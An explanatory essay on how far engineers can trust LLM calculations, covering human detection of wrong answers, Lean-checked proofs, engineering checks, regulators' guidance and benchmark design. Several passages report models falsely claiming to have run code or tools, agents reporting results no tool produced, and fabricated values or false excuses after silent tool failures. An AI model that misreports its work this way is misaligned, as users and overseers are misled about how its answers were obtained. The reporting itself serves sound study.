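Models sometimes say that they ran a program when they didn't, and a user might reasonably trust a number more because of that claim. In the 2025 run of *LLM Mental Math*, for example, DeepSeek V3 mentioned a "reliable computational tool" that didn't exist.

This also happens in ordinary use. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes four real conversations in which a model presented invented output as the result of running code. Users sometimes noticed such inventions and challenged the model, but often they didn't. In other conversations, the model answered an algebra question or gave the result of a short piece of code without saying how it got there. Some users tried very easy sums, perhaps to find out how the model worked, but they couldn't learn this from a correct answer, because the model would probably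 get an easy sum right with or without a program.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted how often 13 agents with simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping reported a tool's result without having run any tool. This happened in zero to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The surrounding software caused much of the problem. If a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, the software accepted the answer and never ran the tool. The models are now old, but a badly designed system could have the same effect on a new one.

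People found these cases hard to spot. Three people marked 100 of the runs, and in eight of those runs the majority accepted a plausible answer even though no tool had run. They could check the answers only against a description of the task, much like a user who doesn't know the correct answer.

Gurram also tested whether agents notice when a tool returns the answer to a different question. After a model wrote its first request, the software changed one detail in it, such as replacing London with Manchester. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered request ran without an error message, the increase was about twice as large (44.7 percentage points).

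A model can be much less likely to make something up after a tool fails if the tool returns an error message. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had models look up values such as bank balances with tools that always failed. When the tool returned an error, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never invented a value or gave a false excuse. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, the model did one or the other 45.3% of the time. The rate across all types of failure was 14.1%, and it fell to 0.9% when the researchers added one sentence telling the model to state, before answering, whether the lookup had worked.

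These were lookups, but calculations can also fail without an error. Python stops with an error if a program divides by zero, whereas the NumPy library usually gives a warning and returns infinity. A badly written equation solver may reach its step limit and return its last guess as if it were the solution. Whoever sets up such a tool for a model should make it stop with an error in these cases. Users who need to know whether a program ran should check the system's own record, because the model's reply is not good evidence.

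### How readily people accept wrong answers

People can miss obvious errors even from an ordinary calculator. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave American university students maths problems and an on-screen calculator programmed to give some wrong answers. They counted a student as suspicious if the student re-entered the whole calculation or gave the right answer despite the calculator's error. The table shows the results of the first two studies and, for each problem, counts only the students who used the calculator.

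| Calculation | Correct answer | Calculator's answer | Suspicious students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

Even when the calculator's answer to the division was more than twice the correct one, 85% of its users showed no suspicion. A rough check would have exposed the error, since 12 × 1,000 is already 12,000. Typing the division in again did not help, because the calculator repeated its error.

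Students who did better on a separate test of numerical skill were more likely to become suspicious. In the second study, so were students who were given the problems as everyday situations. For some of them, the subtraction was about a grandmother's age, for which 114 is implausible. A third study offered gift cards for good performance. Its students scored higher on the separate maths questions than those in the earlier studies, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator than those in the second study.

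The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you?* defends the students, arguing that they had nothing to lose, that people have no particular reason to suspect a calculator, and that nobody has time to question every tool they use. This is fair, since real calculators are so rarely wrong that checking them is mostly a waste of effort, though people do mistype numbers. But users may carry the habit of not checking over to language models, which fail more often and in less familiar ways.

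Palod and colleagues studied this more directly by showing high-school graduates eight answers each from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus each time they judged an answer correctly. Each group of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
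|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full written working | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the working | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The clearest result in Palod and colleagues' table is that people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw. The researchers conclude that written working persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but the table doesn't support this for wrong answers, which people accepted equally often with the full working and with nothing beyond the answer. Each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points mean little, and the apparent benefit of seeing both sides could also be chance.

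Knowing the subject mattered more. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew how to solve the problem judged the answer correctly 80% of the time. Those who said they couldn't solve it were correct 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Engineers checking work in their own field should resemble the first group. But if a model is right 99% of the time, they will get little practice at spotting errors, and they may check its answers less carefully over time.

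### Proofs that a computer has checked

Readers don't have to spot the errors in a proof written for a proof assistant such as Lean. Lean has a small core program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

This became important in October 2026, when OpenAI released AI proofs about two famous computer science problems, each with a Lean version. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a slightly better approximate answer is very hard to compute. The other refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long a basic logic problem must take to solve. Scott Aaronson describes the first in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), and Lance Fortnow describes the second in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Readers who distrust OpenAI or its models can run Lean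 themselves. They still have to trust Lean's core, but it is far smaller than a language model, and programmers have written separate checkers to confirm its results.

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. For example, if someone declares two numbers as natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, so a familiar formula may mean something different. A statement can also be true but useless. Lean will accept a proof that all beams meeting certain conditions are safe if those conditions contradict each other, because no such beam exists.

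MathArena's ArXivLean test asks models for Lean proofs of results from recent research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* explains that a language model translates each statement into Lean, and a human expert then checks the translation. A program called Comparator checks that the model's proof doesn't use special features of Lean to change what the statement means. The expert doesn't have to read the proof, which is usually much longer than the statement.

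The best model, GPT-5.5, proved only 17% of the 41 statements, but its failures were easy to see because Lean rejected them. When a model writes a proof of a false statement in ordinary prose, as many did on BrokenArXiv, a reader without the right expertise might believe it.

### What an engineer can use in place of a proof checker

The proof assistant Lean could confirm the arithmetic in a beam calculation, but not the assumption that the floor will carry offices rather than a library. Engineers have several checks that catch different errors, though none is as strong as a proof assistant.

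The simplest check is to put the answer back into the equation, which takes one step even when finding the answer took several. In the diode example, the voltages across the diode and the resistor must add up to 5. An answer of 0.6965 volts gives a total of 5.003, which is close enough after rounding. An answer of 0.7 volts is only 0.5% too high, but it gives 5.63. If a model gives the resistor's voltage of 4.304 by mistake, the total has 61 digits.

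The person checking should take the equation and its inputs from the original problem, not from the model's program. For example, a diode voltage of 0.577 volts, calculated from the wrong saturation current, satisfies the program's equation. With the correct current, the total is only 0.62 volts, which makes the mistake obvious.

Units catch other mistakes. The bending moment in a beam, the turning effect that makes it bend, is a force multiplied by a distance. For a beam of length L that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load of w newtons per metre, the bending moment at a distance x from one end is

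M = wx(L − x)/2

The units of wx(L − x)/2 are newtons per metre times metres times metres, which multiply to newton-metres, as they should. A formula with an extra L would fail this test, but wx(L + x)/2, with a plus sign where the minus should be, has the right units and is still wrong.

A limiting case exposes that error. The bending moment must be zero at both ends, because the supports let the beam turn freely. The correct formula gives zero at x = 0 and x = L, but the one with the plus sign gives wL² at x = L. However, a formula that gave twice the correct value everywhere would pass both this test and the test of units.

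To catch a wrong answer, an engineer needs a second method, such as a rough hand calculation or a table of standard results. The comparison proves less when the two methods have more in common. Solving the diode equation with two different solvers would test the solvers but not the equation, whereas a measurement on a real diode would test both. At Sleipner A, the manual checks depended too much on the computer analysis to catch its errors.

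A person could ask a model to do all of these checks, and with a code interpreter it could do most of them in seconds. An independent program or person should still confirm the results that matter, because a model that has misunderstood the problem will probably misunderstand the check in the same way. IStructE asks for a similar check on conventional software. In its *Calculation model design and check certificate*, the checker certifies that the data and methods are suitable and that the results are consistent with the inputs and with expectations.

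### Who answers for the result

Engineering bodies agree that using AI does not reduce an engineer's responsibility. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) states that responsibility for signing off work is personal and "cannot be delegated to tools or systems". It recommends more checking as the possible harm increases. It says a quick review is enough for tidying up text, but work that affects safety or design decisions needs formal verification, a clear link to the source data, and independent review. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Work* (2025), from British Columbia's engineering regulator, EGBC, also leaves the professional to consider the risks and legal implications.

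A quick look at the finished work does not meet this standard. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, considers an engineer who used AI to draft a report and design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but only skimmed the designs, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The society's ethics board judged that using AI for the designs was acceptable in itself, but that sealing them without proper control over the work was unethical. Under the society's rules, an engineer who only reviews finished documents, without helping to develop them, does not count as being in charge of the work.

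North Carolina's licensing board for engineers is more specific. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program, and advise them to keep records of calculations, inputs and outputs. A saved Python program makes the output fairly easy to reproduce, because it runs without the model that wrote it. An engineer with only a direct answer would have to work the problem again from the start.

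Advice differs on whether models should calculate at all. Engineering New Zealand's *AI in professional practice* lists repetitive calculations among the things AI can do. In its guidance on language models, IStructE says they can't calculate reliably. IStructE's *Calculation models* advises engineers to ask a model for formulas and references, tell it not to do the calculation, and have a person work through the process. It bases this partly on an answer ChatGPT gave in June 2025 about its own reliability, which is weak evidence even for the models of that time. The document's advice to check every equation against the design code is more useful now, because a model can calculate correctly with a made-up formula.

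IStructE also strongly discourages replacing a human checker with a language model. For the more demanding checks on British roads and bridges, it asks designers to record which model they used and tells checkers not to use the same one. Checkers have to find out which model a tool runs on, because many companies' own AI tools use one from OpenAI or Anthropic. A model from a different company would satisfy this rule, but Ding's evidence that models share wrong answers suggests that conventional software or a hand calculation would be a more independent check.

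## What a mathematics test should allow

An engineer deciding how thoroughly to check a model's answer needs to know roughly how often the model is wrong. Most people estimate this from published test scores, which can depend heavily on whether the model had tools. Tools add a point or two on some tests but more than triple a model's score on others, and they may change which model comes first.

### Convenient numbers

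Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. With a team of 29 experts, they reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests for models, from leading conferences. Only about half of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

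One example from Bean and colleagues is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest that many developers use to test models. Students take it without a calculator, so the people who set it choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. The researchers point out that a model's score on such questions does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers. A real beam, for instance, has to fit its room, so calculations with its length may involve square roots that are not whole numbers.

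AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that works in text can detect a mistake if it arrives at 212.4. Engineering problems don't allow this check, because a length of 212.4 millimetres could be correct.

Some models may remember the answers. In tests for *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model on a low reasoning setting solved two problems from the 2025 exam in about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam, which took place after the model's stated training cutoff. The model had probably seen the 2025 answers, though this isn't proven. If it had, its two correct answers are not evidence that it can calculate.

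Models have become much better at arithmetic since Bean and colleagues wrote their review. In Mohsenvand's October 2026 test, three leading models got every 20-digit product right. AIME scores could not have shown this. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 had already reached 97% on the 2026 exam, and even a perfect score would not show how well the model calculates with awkward numbers.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that users care whether a model can do mathematics well enough to file a tax return or price insurance, rather than how it scores on any particular benchmark. Kearns suggests combining many benchmarks so that their separate faults matter less. This helps when the faults are unrelated, but if all the tests leave out awkward numbers, the combined score won't measure how well the model handles them.

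Whether a test should include arithmetic depends on its purpose. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is meant to measure reasoning, so its creators gave their model a calculator to keep arithmetic slips from affecting the score. Bean and colleagues would build this help into the test, so that every model gets the same amount. The model would answer with an expression, such as 3 × (12 + 5), and the marking program would work it out. This would suit an engineer who wants to know whether a model can set up a calculation, but not someone deciding whether to trust the model's own arithmetic, because the test would no longer measure it.

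### What the rules on tools change

A score without tools depends on understanding the question, remembering formulas, choosing a method and doing the arithmetic, all within a limited number of tokens. A score with tools depends less on the arithmetic and more on deciding when to call a tool, writing working code and reading the output. It also depends on which tools the testers provide and how much the model may use them.

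*Beyond Benchmarks* explains that MathArena has different rules for different tests. On questions from public research papers, such as those in ArXivMath, models get no tools, because a model with web search could find the paper and copy the answer. MathArena accepts that this makes the test less realistic, since people who use models for research often let them search.

The possibility that a model could look up a paper is a good reason to turn off search but not calculation, because a code interpreter can't look up a paper without an internet connection. With both turned off, a wrong answer on ArXivMath may come from a bad idea or from a slip that one line of Python would have prevented, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

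MathArena does let models write and run Python or C++ for problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles for programmers. At first they could make only 20 tool calls per problem, which was plenty for the models of September 2025. A few months later, a user suggested that the limit was holding some newer models back. When MathArena raised it to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score went from 25% to 50%. The original comparison was fair in that every model had the same limit, but DeepSeek's 25% measured how many puzzles it could solve in 20 calls, which MathArena hadn't meant to test.

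Small faults in the tools matter too. MathArena's software reported that C++ programs took almost no time, even when they ran for the full two minutes allowed. Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the system was stopping its programs within a second and began running C++ through the Python tool to get around the problem.

Weaker models may fail because they can't use the tool properly. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote a program for an AIME problem but left out the instruction to print the result, so it received no output. A test that allows tools would count any resulting wrong answer as a failure in mathematics.

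Tools can also make a good model less accurate. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that the accuracy of leading models on simple AIME problems fell by 24% on average when they had tools. However, each model had its own set of simple problems. If these were the problems it had solved without tools, we should expect part of the fall, because a model that solves a problem by luck will often fail the next time, with or without tools.

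### Scores with and without tools

Giving the same model the same test with and without tools is the clearest way to see what tools contribute. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. On the June 2026 ArXivMath questions, the model scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them. The difference is five answers out of 196, which could easily be chance. Anthropic also could not rule out that the model's training data included some of the papers the questions were drawn from. If it did, both scores may be too high, and tools had less room to help.

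Anthropic also gives both scores for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions in dozens of subjects. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, while Claude Opus 5 went from 56.6% to 63.6%. The tools seem to have included web search, because Anthropic lists this test under search and publishes the websites it blocked. The extra points may have come from looking things up, so they are weak evidence of how much tools help with calculation.

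Other developers give only one of the two scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares eight models on the same exam without tools, and the best of them, Kimi K3, scored 46.9%. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's score only with tools, at 57.2%. That is about 10 points higher, but tools added between 4 and 7 points to the Claude models' scores, so tools could account for half of the difference or more.

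Tools had a far larger effect in *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026), which tests models on 69 problems. Each asks for the best example of some mathematical object, and nobody is known to have found the best possible one. One problem asks for a network with as many points as possible, in which each point has at most four neighbours and no two points are more than five steps apart. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra built a valid network of 203 points. The largest published network has 364, so the model scored 203/364, or 0.56.

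An overall score of 100 means that a model matched the reference answers on average, and scores have no upper limit. For 30 problems, the reference is the best published result. For the other 39, it comes from an algorithm that Zhang ran, and may be easier to beat.

| Model | Overall, no tools | Overall, code and web | Compared with best published, no tools | Compared with best published, code and web |
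|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.9 | 143.2 | 0.76 | 0.998 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 180.1 | 0.57 | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9 | 119.4 | 0.25 | 0.961 |

GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 without tools and well behind with them, but this reversal is uncertain. Claude's lead with tools comes entirely from the 39 problems with easier references, where it averaged 2.43 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 4.10) and GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.76 (1.43 to 2.30). The intervals overlap, and because scores have no upper limit, a few outstanding answers can raise the average a lot.

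With tools, all three models came very close to the record on the 30 problems with published results, but none beat it. This is what one would expect if they had copied the published answers from the internet, though they may have worked some out with code.

The two versions of the test also had different limits. Without tools, a model had one attempt and 128,000 tokens, while with tools it had two hours and no token limit. The token limit clearly affected scores for some models. Without tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.9 on a medium reasoning setting but only 43.7 on a high one, because 32 of its 69 answers at the high setting ran out of tokens. Zhang's results therefore show the combined effect of code, web search and extra tokens, whereas Zheng and colleagues' hypersonic test measured the effect of a calculator alone.

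### Tests built for engineering

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *EngiBench* to test engineering separately from mathematics, with problems at three levels. A first-level example is to calculate the energy a drone uses when running at 200 watts for 30 minutes. The answer, 360,000 joules, takes one formula and a conversion from minutes to seconds.

At the second level, a drone has to fly 6 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour. It uses 180 watts on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half, and the question is whether an 8,000 milliamp-hour battery at 11.1 volts is enough. Each half takes six minutes, so the flight needs 21.6 + 18 = 39.6 watt-hours, and the battery holds 88.8. The answer is yes, but a model that overestimated the energy by a factor of two would also answer yes, so marking only the yes or no could miss a large arithmetic error.

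The third level has 43 problems from modelling competitions, like designing a delivery drone that balances range, payload and cost. They have no single right answer, so models and people mark the solutions against a detailed scheme. The best of the 16 models tested, all now old, scored around 7, while the human solutions averaged 8.74.

EngiBench, by Zhou and colleagues, is most useful for its three rewritten versions of each problem at the first two levels. One version changes the numbers and setting, another supplies the formulas and constants, and another leaves only the mathematics. At the second level, changing the numbers and setting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 11.4 points. Supplying the formulas then raised it by 16.6 points, and reducing the problem to pure mathematics added another 15.5. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, changed by no more than 2.5 points at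 any stage.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a description into mathematics, and that calculation is less of a problem. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues' clinical study suggests the same. But the models in EngiBench apparently worked without tools, so even the purely mathematical version tests both choosing the steps and carrying them out. Adding a version that allows a calculator would separate the two.

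Some newer tests give models tools. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model types commands into a computer to complete 66 tasks, including physics simulation and computer-aided design. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks written by scientists and researchers, including some in engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on it, and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6%, according to OpenAI. Hidden tests check the files the model produces.

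*BEAMS* (2026) scores a language model and a modelling program together on tasks such as revising a model or suggesting how to fix it. These tasks are closer to engineers' work than a written exam is. But the scores apply to the whole system, so they do not show how well the language model would do on its own.

### Why unaided ability still matters

Testing models without tools is useful even to engineers who always provide them, because a model needs some unaided ability to detect when a tool has returned a wrong result. A suitable test of this ability would require quick estimates and accept any within, say, 20% of the correct answer.

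Testers could also repeat the experiment that LaCour and colleagues did with students, giving a model a calculator that is sometimes wrong and counting how often the model objects. To avoid BrokenArXiv's weakness, the calculator would also need to give plenty of correct results, so that a model could not get full marks by objecting to everything.

Tools are also sometimes missing. A company may block code execution for security reasons, a program may run out of time, or a model may not bother to call it, as with the Qwen3 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Suppose a model uses a tool for a share c of its calculations, with an error rate of t when it does and u when it doesn't. Its overall error rate is

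c × t + (1 − c) × u

If the model uses the tool for 95% of calculations, and its error rate is 0.1% with the tool and 5% without it, the overall error rate is about 0.35%. Almost three-quarters of the errors come from the one calculation in 20 that the model does without the tool. Halving the unaided error rate would therefore prevent more errors than making the tool perfect.

Tests without tools, especially those that require a direct answer, also show how much a model can compute without writing out its steps. This matters to anyone who relies on reading a model's written steps to oversee it.

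### How many correct answers are enough?

A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it looks. The compounding formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, gives a model's chance of getting n calculations right in a row. The highest error rate p that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n above about 30, this is close to 3/n, which is easier to remember.

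| Correct answers, with no errors | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three models got all 35 answers right in *LLM Mental Math*, but a model that gets one product in 13 wrong would have about a 6% chance of doing the same. In Mohsenvand's test, each of the three leading models got all 180 products and sums of up to 100 digits right, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.7%. To show that a model makes fewer than one error in 1,000 calculations, a tester needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row. If one answer is wrong, the tester needs about 4,700 answers in total.

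These figures assume that the answers are independent. But the 35 answers covered only seven products, and if a model always gets a given product right or always gets it wrong, the repeated answers add no information. The test then effectively has seven correct answers, which are compatible with an error rate of up to 35%.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks can make a score look more precise than it is, as Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench-Science show. Claude Fable 5.1 made 700 attempts, ten at each of 70 tasks, and scored 52.6%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 1.9 points. Anthropic gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models it tested, because each model solves most of the tasks either nearly every time or hardly ever. With errors that large, 700 attempts give only as much precision as about 120 to 200 independent ones.

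A common way of calculating the uncertainty also breaks down when there are no errors. MathArena gives its 95% intervals as

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that this worked better in simulations than more complicated methods. But if p is 1, the part after the ± is zero, so a model with 35 correct answers out of 35 would appear to be perfect with no uncertainty at all.

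For plain arithmetic, 3,000 trials are affordable. A program can write the questions and mark the answers. If each calculation took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, the range Kreitner and colleagues found for earlier reasoning models on hard arithmetic, the whole test would cost $750 to $4,500 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million output tokens. Engineering problems are harder to collect. Zhou and colleagues went through nearly 1,000 competition questions to find 43 that came with official marking schemes. Nobody is likely to write thousands of good problems of that kind, so evidence about rare errors will probably have to come from tests of the separate steps and from records of real use.

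### What an engineer needs to know about a test

A useful result could fit in a few lines, as in this invented example. A model with reasoning switched on, no tools and a limit of 30,000 tokens multiplied 3,000 different pairs of random numbers with four to six significant figures. Two answers were wrong by more than 0.1%, both because of a misplaced digit. In five other cases the model ran out of tokens and gave no answer.

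A test report should specify which tools the model could use, because "with tools" can mean a calculator, a code interpreter or internet search. It should also state any limits on tokens, time and tool calls, as DeepSeek's Project Euler score shows. If the model had no tools, the report should state whether it wrote out its working or answered directly.

Engineers can judge whether a test resembles their own work by the size of its numbers. Most of them need four to six significant figures, which is more than AIME usually requires and far fewer than a 300-digit sum involves. For longer calculations, they also need to know how many steps the test problems took.

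Tolerance is the largest error an answer can have and still be marked correct, and it should usually be a relative error. Kodathala and Vunnam's rounding and the strict marking in *The ORCA Benchmark* both penalised answers that many engineers would accept. Publishing the models' answers would let readers apply their own tolerance.

A report should count each different problem as one trial and list any repeats separately. It can also give an upper limit on the error rate next to the score. Two errors in 3,000 problems, for example, are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.2%.

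What engineers need to check depends on the type of error. They can catch a misplaced decimal point with a rough estimate, but they need a textbook or design code to catch a wrong formula and the original drawing to catch a wrong input. A test should count missing answers separately.
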